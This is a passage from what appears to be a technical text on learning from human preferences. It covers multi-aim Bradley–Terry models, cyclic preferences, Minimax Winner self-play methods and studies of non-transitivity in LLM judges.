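Drago and colleagues accept the hill and extend the Bradley–Terry model. With two aims, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's lead on each. The four answers have the scores

$$\text{first: } \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{second: } -\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{tied: } a \qquad \text{incomparable: } \gamma\,\frac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{\sqrt{2}} + b$$

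where a and b measure how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and γ (here not a discount factor) measures how sensitive the judge is to conflict. The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum for all four. With a = 1, b = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts:

| Lead in speed, lead in safety | First better | Second better | Tied | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
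| 3, 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3, −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

The researchers proved that if the scores are linear functions of known features and training finds the best fit, the error in the predicted answers shrinks as the number of labels grows. If training stops at a local minimum that isn't the best fit, the bound on the error has an extra term that doesn't shrink, and this term is larger when more pairs are incomparable. With two aims, splitting the problem into many convex problems and solving each one avoids this. The researchers have no efficient way to do this with three aims.

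A model that predicts people's answers perfectly gives the sum of the aims, but with two aims it can't show which is speed and which is safety, or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of aims fit the answers equally well. Asking people about each quality by name, as in the study of robot manipulation, avoids this ambiguity but takes more labels.

Ordinary training produces one best policy, whereas this method gives the trainer a range of policies that make different trade-offs. Someone still has to choose among them by deciding, for example, how many minutes avoiding a hard stop is worth. With two aims and perfectly learned predictions, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned aims is also best for some weighting of the true aims, though the range may leave out the most extreme trade-offs.

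### Preferences that run in a circle

Preferences form a *cycle* when judges prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No scores can fit a cycle, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. It can arise even if every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose three runs all repair the date library. Run X makes the smallest change, Run Y adds the most tests, and Run Z has the clearest explanation. Of the judges, 25% rank them X, Y, Z, another 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and the other 35% rank them Z, X, Y. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives:

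| Comparison | Judges who prefer the first run | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% | 43% |
| Y against Z | 65% | 48% |
| Z against X | 75% | 58% |

The model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three comparisons. It gives Run Z the highest score, so an agent trained with a low β would nearly always produce runs like Z, although 65% of judges prefer Y. The result also depends on which pairs the trainer collected. With no comparisons of Z against X, the model would put X first and predict that it beats Z 74% of the time, when the actual figure is 25%.

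### A policy that no other policy beats

If no run is best, the trainer can look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a judge prefers a run from π to a run from π′. This policy is called the *Minimax Winner*. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two players both use it, neither can do better by switching. In the example, it produces runs like X 30% of the time, Y 50% and Z 20%. Against a policy that always produces Z, it wins 0.3 × 25% + 0.5 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% = 50% of the time. It also wins 50% of the time against a policy that always produces X or one that always produces Y.

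Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find this policy by having an agent compete against itself. A judge compares each new run with the agent's recent runs, and the share of comparisons the new run wins becomes its reward, divided equally among its steps. If the agent starts to produce too many runs like Z, runs like Y win more often and so earn more reward, which shifts the agent back towards runs like Y. The researchers proved that the average of the policies over training approaches the Minimax Winner, although the last policy may not. They also proved that fitting a reward model or using DPO can miss the Minimax Winner, though repeating either method often with fresh comparisons may come close on average.

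In simulations with three options and cyclic preferences, the method found almost exactly the right mixture, while training with a reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. When the labels came from a true reward, and so had no cycles, the method learned at least as fast as training with a reward model. With some labels reversed at random, it did about as well as the reward model in some environments but noticeably worse in others, because a reward model averages out some of the noise. All the preferences were simulated, and the agents could ask for new ones at any time.

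Shani and colleagues extended the idea to whole conversations. The judge compares two finished conversations, and the program estimates how each message affects the chance that the judge will prefer its conversation to one by the opposing policy. They proved that their method, which includes a KL penalty, converges to a Nash equilibrium. They tested it on a simulated teacher helping a student learn a topic, with a language model as the judge. Methods that learned from whole conversations clearly beat those that learned from single turns, and the game-based method also beat one that fitted a reward to whole conversations. In a second task, selling a car, it achieved about the same sale price as ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it saw only preferences.

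The advantage over single-turn methods comes from judging whole conversations, not from handling cyclic preferences. The advantage over the fitted reward is more relevant, but it doesn't show that the judge's preferences were cyclic.

Counting wins also ignores how large the wins and losses are. In the earlier gamble, the risky action won 57% of comparisons but was worth less on average because its losses were larger than its wins. The policy that no other policy beats more than half the time would therefore always gamble. A reward model with access to the outcomes can account for the larger losses.

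### How common are cycles?

If cycles are rare, or are mostly mistakes, a single score may be good enough. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often model judges' preferences form cycles. They asked a judge to compare three models' replies to the same instruction, showing it each pair in both orders to reduce order bias. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the models compared. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%.

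Ordinary mistakes could explain figures like these. A judge who tosses a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time, which is only slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo. If a judge has a fixed ranking but makes independent mistakes in a share e of comparisons, the chance of a cycle is

$$(1-e)^2e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

With a mistake rate of 10%, this is 9%, slightly above GPT-4-Turbo's highest figure. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they compared.

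Other measurements suggest that strong judges rarely produce cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports cycles in 2% of triples in one set of GPT-4o labels. It also finds that judges comparing pairs produced more cycles when they wrote out their reasoning first, even though this made them more accurate. *ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles as inconsistencies and removes them from the data used to train model judges.

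Cycles still deserve attention for two reasons. First, these studies tested single model judges, whereas the cycle among Runs X, Y and Z came from combining the preferences of groups of people who want different things. Second, GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were about equally good. Training tends to make an agent's attempts more alike, so cycles could become more common later in training, although mistakes also become more common.

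A trainer can check whether a cycle is real by having the same judges repeat their comparisons, as in the earlier test for telling disagreement from inconsistency. If the cycle persists and the trainer has recorded who gave each label, the trainer should be able to identify the groups of judges behind it. Training a separate policy for each group might serve people better than training one policy that chooses among X, Y and Z at random.
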